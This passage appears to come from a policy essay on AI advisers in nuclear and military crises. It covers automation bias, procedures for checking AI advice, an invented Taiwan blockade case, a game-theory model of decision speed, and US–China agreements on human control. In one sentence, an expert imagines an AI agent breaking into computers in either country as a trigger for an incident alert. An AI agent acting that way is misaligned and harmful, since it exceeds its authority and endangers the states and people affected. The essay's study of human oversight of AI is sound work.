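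Most presidents are also more like the weaker players. They take office with little or no practice in nuclear crises, so an alert alone may not help them much unless experienced advisers are in the room. Poulidis and colleagues add that when speed matters more than reflection, a recommended action can be the better choice, as when a cockpit system tells pilots how to avoid a collision, provided the advice is reliable. Reliability is much harder to establish for advice in a nuclear crisis than for a cockpit warning.

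### Six procedures for checking the advice

A government can require its officials to test AI advice and can decide how they do it. Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* collects recommendations from a research project at the Australian National University, funded by the Australian government. Several of them fit the six procedures below. The times are rough estimates, not measurements, and assume a crisis that lasts days.

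| Procedure | Failure it targets | Time during the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Record a human judgement before seeing the AI's | Officials adjust their views to the machine's | 10 to 20 minutes |
| Check through an independent source | A false report behind the advice | Minutes to several hours |
| Ask a second AI system with different training | An error peculiar to one system | Minutes to run, an hour to compare |
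| Assign a dissenter | Deference within the group | One or two hours |
| Require a pause before irreversible acts | Momentum towards an order | Hours, fixed in advance |
| Rehearse with failing systems | Complacency and lost skills | None, but days beforehand |

Recording a human judgement first takes little effort and gives officials something to compare the machine's answer with. The aircraft experiments provide limited support for this practice, because all the participants answered before they saw the advice and there was no comparison group that saw the advice first. They show only that people who have already given an answer still change it fairly often.

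The written judgements have to be specific, such as "escort, with a 40 percent chance that China fires". A vague judgement like "a firm but measured response" would fit any option the AI might rank first. Staff would also have to hold back the AI's summary until everyone had written something down, because officials who have already read it can't give an independent view. One drawback is that people tend to defend what they have put in writing, so they may reject good advice from the AI to protect an earlier estimate.

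**Independent sources.** The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are the best evidence for checking a machine's output against independent sources, and research on automation bias also supports it. In a 2025 review cited by Kahn and her co-authors, Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the output themselves. Explanations that are too simple or that take a lot of mental effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

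The error about the Chinese ship concerned a detail, its cargo. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that people will leave technical and tactical details to software and spend more time on higher-level choices, such as whether an action is lawful. Independent sources for checking such details will become harder to find as AI spreads through the intelligence agencies. If a second agency had used a chatbot to summarise the same intercept, staff who called that agency might have heard the same false claim about the cargo. Staff therefore need to ask who has read the original, and a procedure that requires only "two sources" can easily leave this question out.

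IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, has a programme called REASON that develops software to point out weak reasoning in analysts' reports and suggest evidence the analysts overlooked. A second AI system used in this way could find a gap in an argument within minutes. It is less useful for confirming the first system's advice, because systems from different developers can make the same errors.

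Staff should give the second system the original material, because if it reads only the first system's summary, it can't find what the summary left out. This check most easily becomes a formality when someone reports that "both systems agree" without saying what each had read. If the systems disagree, somebody has to find out why, and a government that can't do so before the deadline will have lost time and be left with two conflicting opinions.

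One of the Australian briefs, by Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo, recommends a permanent "challenge function" for intelligence produced with AI. Heng wants governments to build the habit in normal times because officials are unlikely to start questioning a system during a crisis. Britain's defence ministry had a similar aim with its 2018 handbook, *The Good Operation*, which tells staff that anyone may challenge a plan. The handbook followed an official inquiry into the Iraq war that had criticised groupthink.

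Historical support for using dissenters is mixed. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet forces, and then revised them. Much of Team B's alarm later proved exaggerated, so dissenters can also make a government's estimates worse. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued against escalation in Vietnam in 1964 and 1965. President Johnson heard him out but escalated anyway. Ball's colleagues came to see him as the resident devil's advocate, so officials could feel that they had considered the other side.

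A president can make the dissenter harder to ignore by requiring a written answer to their strongest point before she signs an order. She also has to choose the right person for the role. In another of the briefs, the sociologist Jenny Davis wants "experts-in-the-loop", senior people who know the subject and have basic training in AI. An engineer could explain how the system ranks its options but might not notice that it had misjudged the Chinese government.

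Erskine and Davis warn that a government can build automation bias into its procedures by cutting the time allowed for checks, so that officials come to see the checks as redundant or have no chance to make them. A rule that requires a pause would protect that time even when a general says the ships are ready. Renic, in a brief in the same collection, proposes testing how much time people need by having officials make decisions at different speeds in virtual-reality exercises. Researchers would look for the speed at which people can no longer reason about the choice or override the system. The results would be a better basis for a rule than an arbitrary number of hours.

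Osonde Osoba, a researcher at RAND, raises the main objection to requiring a pause. He describes a hypothetical state whose procedures for responsible AI slow its decisions so much that they weaken its ability to deter an attack. A president would therefore need a way to waive the pause, but a rule she can waive may not last long. One safeguard is to make her state in writing which irreversible loss she expects during the pause. The rule can also fail unnoticed. If nobody has a task during the pause, officials will spend it on preparations, and the order will be harder to cancel at the end than at the beginning.

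**Rehearsal with failing systems** is the only one of the six options that adds no time during the crisis. The cadets' results suggest that training can reduce automation bias. The finding about constantly accurate systems suggests that an exercise in which the AI adviser is always right may teach officials to stop checking. In a better exercise, the system would sometimes give a confident but false report or miss something important, and participants would not know when.

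Such exercises lose much of their value if the president sends a deputy or if everyone knows when the planted error will appear. They can also cause a false alarm, as a training tape did in the United States in November 1979. Any staff that plants false intelligence for practice has to make sure that none of it reaches a real briefing.

These steps require staff to hold back the AI's summary, call the collectors, run the second system and prepare the dissent, and the same few officials may already be arranging the next meeting. The National Security Council has fewer than 100 staff and may have to skip some of these steps. Involving more people in a secret decision also makes a leak more likely. When staff are short, the written judgement and one call to someone who has read the original are probably the most useful steps for the time they take.

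### The same recommendation in two meetings

An invented example shows what the procedures might change. At four on Monday afternoon, the AI adviser recommends sending the naval escort straight through the blockade. It estimates a 70 percent chance that Chinese ships will let the convoy pass, mainly because of an intercepted order for their captains to avoid collisions. The order is real, but the program that summarised it left out the line saying that it expired at midnight on Sunday.

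In the fast version, the president meets her advisers at 4:30, with the ranking already on the screen. The secretary of defense says the ships can leave at six. The president asks how reliable the system is, and an aide replies that it did well in last month's exercise. The secretary of state thinks 70 percent is too high, but she has no figure of her own and keeps quiet. Someone asks whether intelligence staff have checked the intercept, and someone else answers that it came from them. At 4:55 the president orders the convoy to sail through.

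The next night a Chinese ship rams the leading freighter. The president has to respond within the hour, and her advisers have never discussed what they would do if the Chinese resisted.

The deliberate version starts at the same time with the same recommendation, but the screen is off, so the advisers can't see it yet. Each of the six advisers writes down a preferred option and the chance that the convoy gets through unharmed. Their estimates range from 30 to 75 percent. When the AI's ranking appears ten minutes later, the secretary of state can point to her 35 percent and ask what information the system has that she does not. The president asks which report would change the ranking if it were wrong, and her staff name the intercepted order.

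An official calls the agency that collected the order. The analyst who wrote the covering note has read only the summary, so he confirms it. The official asks for someone who has seen the original, and at seven a linguist finds the missing line. Meanwhile, a second AI system, given only the first one's summary, has produced the same assessment. After staff give it the full text, its estimate of the chance of a safe passage falls to 45 percent.

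That evening the assigned dissenter argues for an airlift instead. She does not persuade the group, but her questions make them decide what the convoy's commander should do if a ship blocks his way. Most of them then get some sleep. At eight on Tuesday morning the president orders the convoy to sail, but to wait outside the blockaded waters until she gives a second order.

The deliberate version took about fifteen hours longer, and perhaps four of those hours were spent checking. An invented case can always be written so that the check finds something. If the order to the Chinese captains had still been in force, the president might have made the same choice as in the fast meeting, and China would have had a night to bring up more ships. The deliberate procedure could also have failed if the official had stopped after the first call. The group would then have become more confident in a false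 report, with a record showing that somebody had checked it.

Some steps from the deliberate version would have fitted into the fast one. The written estimates took ten minutes, and asking which report mattered most took one minute. Even at five to five, an order to stop outside the blockade would have given her staff time to find the missing line.

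## Can one government slow down if its rival does not?

If the convoy waits outside the blockade while American staff check an intercept, the Chinese government could use those hours to move more ships into place or land troops on an island. Each government's willingness to slow down therefore depends partly on how fast it expects the other to act, and neither can see how the other decides.

### The fear of losing before anyone can decide

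Michael Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills* describes how such expectations could push states towards speed. The article is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, GovAI's summary of a talk on the same argument, the two characteristics he considered most important for stability are that such weapons may act faster than people can and that they may leave people with less control over the battlefield.

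*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that a government whose opponent has a decision advantage may fear losing a conventional war so quickly that its leaders would be killed, or have no time to think, before deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. It can protect itself by planning to launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles arrive, or by authorising officers in advance to use nuclear weapons. Both plans reassure leaders who expect to be killed early, but they leave less time to discover a false alarm.

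Horowitz adds that what matters is how fast a government believes its rival is. Officials who boast about decision advantage may therefore make a rival hurry, even if their own software is mediocre.

In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, except in fields such as cyber warfare where people are too slow. He added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate to machines, in which case "we'll have to make decisions on how we can best compete".

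Horowitz also gives a reason to doubt that fast conventional war must lead to fast nuclear decisions. Nuclear powers already plan for losing a conventional war, and a government with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate after a week of defeats. This is less reassuring if the government's conventional and nuclear forces share radars and communications, because an attack meant to win the conventional war could also cut its leaders off from their nuclear weapons.

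### When two fast systems meet

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer are more concerned with what happens when two fast systems respond to each other. Altmann is a physicist and Sauer is a political scientist, and both belong to a group that campaigns for arms control of military robots.

In one imagined scenario, two governments in a severe crisis have swarms of armed drones close together. A swarm that waits may be destroyed, so the software has to respond to signs of an attack within a split second. It might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and open fire. The other swarm would fire back, and both governments would learn of a battle that neither had ordered. Engineers could not have tested how the swarms would interact, because they can't run trials with the enemy's software.

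Similar things have happened in commerce. In 2011 two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs kept responding to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Nobody bought it before one of the sellers stepped in. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped to bring down share prices in New York within minutes, until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. But a stock exchange has an authority that can enforce rules on everyone, as Altmann and Sauer point out, and no such authority can order two rival navies to stop.

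The textbook case is slightly encouraging for a government that wants to slow down alone, because one seller was enough to end the spiral. If Washington doesn't respond, Beijing's software has no new American move to react to. But the seller risked nothing by stepping in, whereas a navy that holds its fire may lose ships. The comparison is also looser for AI advisers than for drones, because people still read the advice and give the orders. Two governments that consult their systems every few hours could enter a similar spiral, but they would have many more chances to stop it.

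### A game between two governments

A simple game shows when a government should slow down even if it does not know what its rival will do. Each of two governments chooses a slow or a fast procedure for deciding whether to use force. The numbers rating each outcome are invented, and higher is better.

| | Rival is slow | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| This government is slow | 4 | 1 |
| This government is fast | 3 | 2 |

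Both governments do best when both are slow, because they avoid wars that neither wants. Either one does worst when it is slow and its rival is fast.

Let q be the chance that the rival is slow. On average, the government can expect

- from being slow: 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q
- from being fast: 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

Being slow is better when 1 + 3q is greater than 2 + q, which means when q, the chance that the rival is slow, is greater than one half. If each government thinks the other is probably fast, both will choose speed and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 each would get if both were slow. Reassurance can help. A government that puts the chance of a slow rival at 40 percent should be fast, but if an agreement persuades it that the chance is 60 percent, it should slow down.

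Now suppose a fast government can exploit a slow one, for example by seizing an island overnight, and this raises its payoff from 3 to 5. The expected payoff from being fast is then 5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 3q, which is always one more than the payoff from being slow. Even a government that is certain its rival will be slow does better by being fast. Promises to be slow are useless in this version unless somebody can detect and punish cheating.

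A secure second-strike capability, by contrast, makes being slow less risky. If a slow government knows its forces will survive whatever a fast rival does, its worst payoff might rise from 1 to 3. Being slow is then worth 4q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + q, which is always one more than being fast was worth in the original game.

| Version | Being slow | Being fast | When slowing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 + 3q | 2 + q | If q is above one half |
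| Speed against a slow rival is worth 5 | 1 + 3q | 2 + 3q | Never |
| Secure forces raise the worst result to 3 | 3 + q | 2 + q | Always |
| Both changes | 3 + q | 2 + 3q | If q is below one half |

In the last row, a government with secure forces can safely be slow against a fast rival, because those forces protect it from the rival's haste. But it can still gain by acting quickly, so it is tempted to do so if it expects the rival to be slow.

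A government that slows down can sometimes lead its rival to do the same. Suppose that only the first government has secure forces, and that being fast against a slow rival is worth 3. The first government will be slow whatever its rival does. If the second government knows this, it will slow down too, because being slow is worth 4 to it and being fast is worth 3. If being fast against a slow rival is worth 5 instead, the second government will be fast, but the first still does better by staying slow, which gives it 3 instead of 2.

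Altmann and Sauer's argument lowers the value of the outcome in which both sides are fast. Suppose two fast systems are so likely to start an accidental war that this outcome is worth only 1. If q is the chance that the rival is slow, being fast yields 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q, and slowing down is the better choice whenever q is above zero. Governments that underestimate the danger of accidents may therefore choose speed by mistake.

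Different decisions in the same crisis can fit different versions. The United States has submarines that would survive an attack, so the third version probably describes its response to a missile warning. The second version is closer to a race for one of Taiwan's outlying islands, because troops who arrive first are hard to remove. A government gains less from deciding overnight in a blockade that takes weeks to have its effect.

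In the game, each government must also choose one speed for all its decisions. In practice, a president can let her ships defend themselves within seconds and still take a day to decide whether to attack the mainland. She should reserve the slow procedure for decisions where the rival gains little from her delay.

### Why secure governments can afford to wait

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* applies a similar idea to AI adoption. Horowitz argues that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is that it can retaliate, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. For a confident state, an automatic launch system would add little to its ability to retaliate but could fail disastrously. A state that expects to lose its missiles in the first hour may accept more errors in return for speed.

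Horowitz sees signs of this in how governments behave. Senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, and the US Air Force decided to keep a crew aboard the nuclear-capable B-21 bomber. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon. Horowitz expects vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation.

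Russia fits the theory poorly because it has a large nuclear force that could survive an attack. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed systems to its weaker conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He also suggests that autocratic leaders may like automation because they distrust their soldiers, and automation leaves fewer people able to refuse an order. Both explanations are plausible, but with several causes to choose from, the theory can explain almost any country's choice afterwards, which makes it harder to prove wrong. Horowitz says the evidence will have to come in the years ahead.

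The theory implies that a government can influence how quickly its rival wants to act. If the United States used AI to track China's missile submarines, Chinese leaders would have more reason to launch early in a crisis. Horowitz observes that tracking an opponent's submarines may appeal to a navy and still make both countries less safe. He doubts that such tracking will soon be good enough for a disarming strike, because following submarines would take huge numbers of quiet, long-lasting sensors, and mobile launchers on land can move before a strike arrives. But leaders can become hasty merely because they doubt their forces would survive, so a government that wants a patient opponent has some reason not to threaten that opponent's means of retaliation.

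Secure nuclear forces don't protect everything at stake in a crisis. American missile submarines make it very unlikely that China could disarm the United States in a first strike, but they don't protect a freight convoy in the Taiwan Strait. A president may still feel that she has to hurry to save the convoy.

### When trust and performance diverge

Horowitz expects the danger from AI to change with people's experience of it, and he divides this into three periods:

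1. People first expect more than the technology can deliver, and automation bias is most dangerous.
2. After disappointments or accidents, they trust it less than it deserves, even though it has improved.
3. With more experience, their expectations come to match its performance.

The Patriot air defence system illustrates the first period. In 2003 its crews relied on it to tell friend from foe, and as a result they shot down aircraft from their own side. For the second period, Horowitz cites Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though better rifles were already reliable.

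If he is right, slowing down helps most in the first period, when a system makes more mistakes than its users expect. In the second, a cautious government can make the mistake of rejecting a good detector that would have exposed a false alarm. A slow procedure should therefore still allow AI that helps with checking. Horowitz adds that a little too much distrust may be useful in missile warning, because it keeps people looking for errors.

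The three periods are a rough guide, since some technologies never go through a phase of exaggerated hopes. Two rivals may also be in different periods at the same time. A government that has just suffered an embarrassing failure might add checks while its opponent, still impressed by its own system, removes its own. The cautious government would then face a rival that is fast and overconfident.

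### How people react to an opponent's machines

Whether a fast rival gains anything depends partly on how its opponents react. Two groups of researchers have studied such reactions with survey experiments. In one, by Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, participants were more willing to retaliate for a deadly accident if the weapon used AI.

This suggests that relying on AI weapons has a drawback that enthusiasts may overlook. A government whose people have died has reason to be wary of its own first reaction. A slow procedure would give officials time to ask whether the other side intended the attack. But survey participants answer at once, so the experiment can't show whether a day of explanations from the adversary would have calmed them.

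The other experiment concerns threats. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that nuclear threats seldom help a state gain territory because carrying them out would invite nuclear retaliation and violate a strong norm against using nuclear weapons. An opponent can therefore expect a leader to back down at the last moment. If a machine will launch automatically, no leader has to decide to carry out the threat.

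In the Estonia experiment, automation made Russia's threat more believable to the British public and made members of parliament readier to back down. In the game, such threats could raise the value of speed against a slow rival from 3 towards 5. They also complicate Horowitz's theory about secure states. Perimeter was meant to guarantee Soviet retaliation, which matters most to a government that fears for its forces. A government confident in its forces might instead automate its threats to take something from a neighbour, in which case secure forces would no longer be a sign of caution.

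The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the headline suggests. If about half of the roughly 100 members of parliament read each version, chance alone could easily produce the gap of about nine points between the two groups' answers. The larger public sample is stronger evidence, but citizens would not make the decision.

A government would also find it hard to prove that a real threat was automated. The researchers told participants whether the system was automated, but Russia would have to convince NATO that nobody in Moscow could switch it off, and a country might easily lie about that. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that most leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. The experiment shows why automated threats might tempt a reckless government, but it gives little evidence of how many governments would want them.

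### Agreements about who decides, and how long they have

Governments could try to slow down together. A 1985 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, offers a useful standard for judging such agreements. It called weapons destabilising if they add incentives in a crisis "to attack quickly before there is much time to collect reliable information". By that standard, an agreement makes a crisis safer if it gives leaders more time to decide, or less reason to fear waiting. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe pursued this aim by limiting forces that could launch a surprise attack.

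Most agreements on military AI deal with who makes the decision, not how quickly they make it. In July 2022 France, Britain and the United States declared, in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that people would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi reached a similar understanding in November 2024. A leader could approve a machine's recommendation after ten seconds and still comply with both.

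These promises have some value because they rule out a system that launches without asking anyone, and a person needs at least a short briefing before approving a launch. The governments that signed the 2022 statement also showed restraint without waiting for their rivals, since neither Russia nor China signed it. All three signatories have missile submarines, as Horowitz's theory would predict.

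The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers much more than nuclear weapons. It is not legally binding, and although about sixty countries have endorsed it, China and Russia had not by the end of 2024. Its provisions on training and testing could help officials spot more of a machine's mistakes in a short check, but the declaration does not give them more time to check.

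Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement that could do more to give governments time to decide. He models it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules and signals for United States and Soviet warships. Governments would tell each other about the autonomous systems they deploy, so that an accident would be easier to recognise as an accident.

Suppose an uncrewed Chinese boat rams an American tanker. Without any agreement, the president has to guess whether Beijing ordered it, and people tend to react more strongly to accidents that involve AI. With an agreement, her staff could compare what the boat did with what China had said about it, and call a named office in Beijing. They might learn within an hour that the boat had also failed on an earlier patrol. The agreement would give the president a reason to wait for an explanation, though it would not change any deadline.

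Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, and thinks the original only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. In a crisis, a government could order an attack and call it a malfunction. It could also hide a real malfunction to avoid revealing a weakness.

The American and Chinese armed forces already hold talks that such an agreement could build on. They met in Shanghai in November 2026 to review their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier that month. The Chinese navy's account of the Shanghai talks does not mention autonomous systems.

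| Agreement | Human authority | Decision time |
|---|---|---|
| French, British and American statement, 2022 | People control nuclear decisions | No minimum |
| Biden–Xi understanding, 2024 | The same, for China and the United States | No minimum |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | General norms for responsible use | Could make short checks better |
| Autonomous Incidents Agreement (proposed) | Leaves it open | Could delay retaliation after an accident |
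| American–Chinese incident channel, 2026 | Leaves it open | Could bring quick explanations, if it works |

### The American–Chinese incident channel

The United States and China agreed to set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents and to continue a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), an AFP report carried by Khaleej Times. Xinhua, China's official news agency, gave much the same account in *Urgent* (2026). The White House announced the channel on 25 September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington.

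On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China were setting up the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that they planned their next round of talks for 27 November.

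*US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the American government's international broadcaster VOA, includes several experts' views on what might trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell the other side. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

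As described, the channel would help if an AI agent disabled a Chinese radar during the blockade. Washington could say within minutes that it had not ordered the attack, although Beijing might not believe it. The channel would help less with mistakes by AI advisers, which happen inside a government and may look like ordinary policy from outside. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship because of a chatbot's false report, Washington would have had to discover the mistake before it could warn anyone, and then admit it.

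The channel may also end up in the wrong part of government. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led it for the United States and Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China. Their access to their presidents would help in a crisis, but an alert about a drone or a missile radar also has to reach military commanders, and nothing published so far explains how it would.

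By the American account, Trump and Xi went far beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", in the words of The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

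The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether the agreement would let one person approve a whole operation or require a commander to confirm every strike. If one approval were enough, the opening assault on Iran would have complied, since Trump ordered it, and the agreement would have done nothing for the staff who had too little time to check the targets.

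Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces also want AI to act faster than their opponents. He warned that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on AI's recommendations. An agreement that a person must be involved does not prevent this reliance.

### Checking whether a rival has slowed down

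Even with a well-written agreement, each government would wonder whether the other was keeping it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work in practice. In the original version of the game, a promise helps only if it raises the other side's estimate of q, and a promise that nobody can check may raise it very little.

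Altmann and Sauer explain why checking weapons is so hard. An autonomous drone and a remotely controlled one can look identical, because the difference may be a single software setting. No government would let a rival inspect the software that runs its weapons. Even if one did, it could change the setting back within minutes of the inspectors leaving.

One proposal is to record how each attack was carried out. Each weapon would carry a "glass box" that kept secure records of its sensor data and all exchanges with its operators. If one government suspected another of breaking the rules, it could ask for the encrypted records of a particular attack, and an international body would examine them. The records could show whether a person had approved the attack and perhaps how long that person had taken. The prospect of an inquiry might make governments less inclined to cheat. But the inquiry would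 come after the attack, so the records would not help a president judge during a crisis whether her opponent is moving at machine speed.

An AI adviser is even harder to monitor than a drone. The equivalent of a glass box would have to record the questions a president's staff asked, the system's answers and how long the staff discussed them. No president would give a foreign government that record during a crisis, because it would reveal what she feared and what she was prepared to concede. Horowitz also worries, more generally, that explaining how a system works may help a rival improve its own.

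Governments can observe the readiness of each other's forces more easily than the settings of each other's software. Cold War confidence-building measures included limits on readiness and military operations, as well as inspections and exchanges of information. Limits on readiness directly protect time for deliberation. If ships must stay two days' sailing from a blockade, neither government can act on a hasty decision by attacking with them within the hour, whatever its software recommends. Each government can check the ships' positions by satellite, and moving ships takes far longer than changing a software setting. Altmann and Sauer consider a similar limit to keep rival swarms of autonomous weapons from interacting, but they doubt that states would give up so much military capability.

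A government can also take such a step alone, as the president does when she orders the convoy to wait outside the blockaded waters. Chinese commanders can see that the ships have stopped without knowing how her staff reached that decision. They can also see that nobody is challenging the blockade for now. The order is therefore safest if the ships can defend themselves while they wait and China can gain little in one night.
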